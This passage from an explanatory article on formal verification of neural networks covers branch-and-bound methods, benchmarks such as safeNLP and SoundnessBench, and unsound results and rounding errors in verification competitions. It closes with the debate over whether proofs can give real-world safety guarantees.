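Some of the classifier's information stays fixed during a run, such as the first bound, how close the best attack came to succeeding, and the number of unstable neurons. The rest changes as the search proceeds, including the number of branches, the share of them already closed, and the current bounds.

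A threshold of 0.5 stops runs early, while 0.99 requires stronger evidence. A mistaken prediction can stop a run that would have found a proof, but it can't produce a false proof, because the verifier always returns "unknown" after an early stop.

The method reduced total running time by an average of 64% across three branch-and-bound verifiers while solving a comparable number of problems. It needs full-length training runs first, so it is most useful for checking thousands of images on the same network. It doesn't make the hard problems solvable, and Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers still don't know what makes some problems harder than others.

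### What replaces patterns when activations are smooth

On/off patterns exist because ReLU has two straight pieces. Functions such as the sigmoid or the square are curved, so no finite number of splits makes them exactly linear. Shi, Jin and colleagues extended branch and bound to such functions in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024). Their method, GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, divides the function's input range into intervals and computes new bounding lines on each.

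A small example shows how this changes the search. Suppose two separate neurons both square the same input, and

f = 0.1 + x² − x², for x between −1 and 1.

The true value is always 0.1. On an interval of width w, the curve x² lies between the line joining its ends and its tangent at the midpoint. These lines are parallel and w²/4 apart vertically, so bounding the two squares separately gives a lower bound of 0.1 − w²/4.

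| Equal intervals | Width of each | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0375 |

The proof needs four intervals. If the function used ReLUs instead of squares, one split would be enough, provided the verifier recomputed its limits. Repeated halving would need 32 intervals if the constant were 0.001 instead of 0.1, and would never prove that f ≥ 0 if the constant were 0.

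The number of cases therefore depends not only on the network but also on the margin and on where the verifier cuts, so a scarcity of activation patterns can't explain success on these networks. A sigmoid is almost flat below −4, for example, so cutting the range from −10 to 2 in the middle leaves nearly all the curvature in the upper half. According to the α,β-CROWN team's description in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), GenBaB makes better branching decisions by choosing where to cut.

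Verification can be practical even when a network contains smooth functions. One 2026 benchmark combines networks that predict settings for an electricity grid with formulas for violations of the grid's physical limits. The combined networks contain ReLUs, sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines. α,β-CROWN decided 68 of the 69 problems, 62 of them with proofs.

### Attempts on language models

safeNLP, a benchmark of small text classifiers, shows how far the competition has moved towards language models. It has two datasets, one of questions from people who want to know whether they are talking to a machine and one of medical questions. The language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons classifies it.

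Each input region in the benchmark is the smallest box that contains the vectors of a set of variants of one sentence. Some variants change letters or words, and others are paraphrases written by another language model, Vicuna. The property to verify is that the classifier gives the correct answer everywhere in the box.

α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. However, the proofs cover only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT. A new paraphrase could produce a vector outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Conversely, a counterexample inside the box might not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 failures may be harmless.

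The creators suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger language systems. Verification would guarantee how the filter treats certain vectors, but not what the larger system writes. Ladner and colleagues cite early work aimed at large GPT models, but none of the benchmarks they describe requires a proof about a model that generates text. Such a proof is difficult because the outputs are long, the networks are large, and a requirement such as "gives no harmful medical advice" has no agreed mathematical definition.

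### Wrong answers that the competition can and can't detect

The organisers recorded 1,135 incorrect results in the regular track, including missing and invalid counterexamples. A new tool, Agate, accounts for 955. Its developer reports that a late bug corrupted the tool's counterexamples, which is less dangerous than reporting a false property as proved. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one.

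α,β-CROWN's one wrong answer was probably an invalid counterexample rather than a false proof. Under the rules, a proof counts as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and no tool had an accepted answer for that problem.

The same rule means that a false proof can earn full points if nobody finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports "proved" if the outputs it has seen suggest that no violation exists. Its developer openly describes these answers as unsound, yet 204 of them counted as correct without proof, though they may all be true.

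The tool ACT's results on vision transformers also need caution. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, taking around a second on most of those listed, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. Either ACT has a much better method for these networks or some of its proofs are invalid. The benchmark can't easily settle which, because its creators removed most problems where a counterexample could be found, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. On another benchmark, where eight problems had counterexamples, ACT got one right and seven wrong.

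Brix and colleagues describe a precedent on the same kind of network, an error in the 2024 version of Marabou that the α,β-CROWN team discovered on the vision transformer benchmark. Marabou passed the problem to the commercial solver Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected.

SoundnessBench, with its planted counterexamples, is a better test. The 2026 version had 60 problems.

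| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 530 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 210 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | −930 |

CORA found none of the planted counterexamples but, as a sound verifier should, it didn't report any of those properties as proved. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, which may have helped its tool find more counterexamples than the others.

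Developers can also test a verifier by checking the bounds it computes inside the network. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that each value falls within its bounds. A value outside its bounds proves that the verifier has a bug, but passing the test doesn't prove that it has none.

### Rounding errors

Even a correct proof about a network may not hold for the program that runs it. Proofs usually treat weights and inputs as real numbers, while computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Take the function

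f = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 − 0.5, for x between 1 and 2.

In exact arithmetic, f = x − 0.5, which is at least 0.5. But near 100 million, the numbers that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent are 8 apart, so adding x has no effect and the program returns −0.5. A proof that f is positive would be correct in exact arithmetic but wrong about the program's output.

Trained networks rarely contain numbers this large, so their rounding errors are usually much smaller. These errors matter most when the margin is close to zero. The order of operations can also change the result, so the same network may behave slightly differently on another machine.

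Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations. If it rounds a lower bound up, it may declare a false property proved. A verifier can prevent this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which makes the bounds slightly looser. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the PyRAT team's statement that its tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic. In 2026 the team limited this claim to CPU runs, and it entered the competition on a GPU machine.

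The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the constraints, so one tool could prove the original property while another earned points for a "counterexample" just outside the permitted region. In 2026 the input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output missed its target by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but the organisers didn't use that counterexample to reject another tool's proof. This makes the scoring fairer, though the check still relies on one program that rounds its results.

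### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof is harder to check because it covers every input in the region. With proof production, the verifier records enough of its steps for a separate, simpler program to check the proof.

The earlier two-neuron example shows what such a record could contain. With both neurons on, f = 2.5 − 2·x1, and x1 is at most 1. The verifier records the number 2, which lets the checker confirm the identity

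f = 0.5 + 2·(1 − x1).

The bracket can't be negative, so f is at least 0.5. Finding suitable multipliers may require a long optimisation, but checking them requires only algebra, and the checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. The checker must also confirm that the closed subproblems together cover the whole input region.

These proof records can be long because a full proof has to include a justification for every closed leaf. Better bounds and splits reduce the number of leaves, which makes proofs shorter as well as faster to find.

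A checked proof lets users accept a result without trusting the large, complicated verifier that produced it, which is especially attractive when a coding model wrote most of the verifier. They still have to trust the checker and the files that describe the network and the property. The competition doesn't yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a longer-term goal.

### What a proved property leaves open

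Advocates see formal guarantees as evidence that testing can't provide. Ladner and colleagues call them essential for certification and reliability in safety-critical applications. The aerospace company Collins makes a similar case for networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. Its benchmark includes the requirement that predictions move in the right direction when certain sensor readings change. α,β-CROWN proved 45 of the benchmark's 62 properties and found counterexamples to the other 17, which are also useful to an engineer because each identifies a specific fault.

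However, a proof covers only the specified region and requirement. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera moves slightly while a network identifies an indoor object. α,β-CROWN decided 99 of the 100 problems, proving that the requirement held in 93. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how the network would perform on a robot crossing a room.

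A property can also leave out much of what matters. The benchmark for an object detector requires at least one box to identify the original object with enough confidence. The detector could satisfy this and still report several objects that aren't there.

Some researchers want to extend proofs from individual networks to whole systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose combining a model of the world, a formal safety requirement and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the requirement in that model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and models, not to the physical world. He doubts that researchers can model the most serious risks accurately enough for strong guarantees.

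This dispute already arises on a small scale in the competition, where one benchmark tests whether a network keeps a drone stable. That is much closer to a safety requirement than the label of a single image. α,β-CROWN decided all 80 problems and proved that the property holds in 68. But the drone in these proofs is a small ReLU network trained to imitate the equations of two-dimensional drone motion. The proofs would apply to a real drone only if the imitation were close enough, and showing that requires separate error bounds and flight tests.
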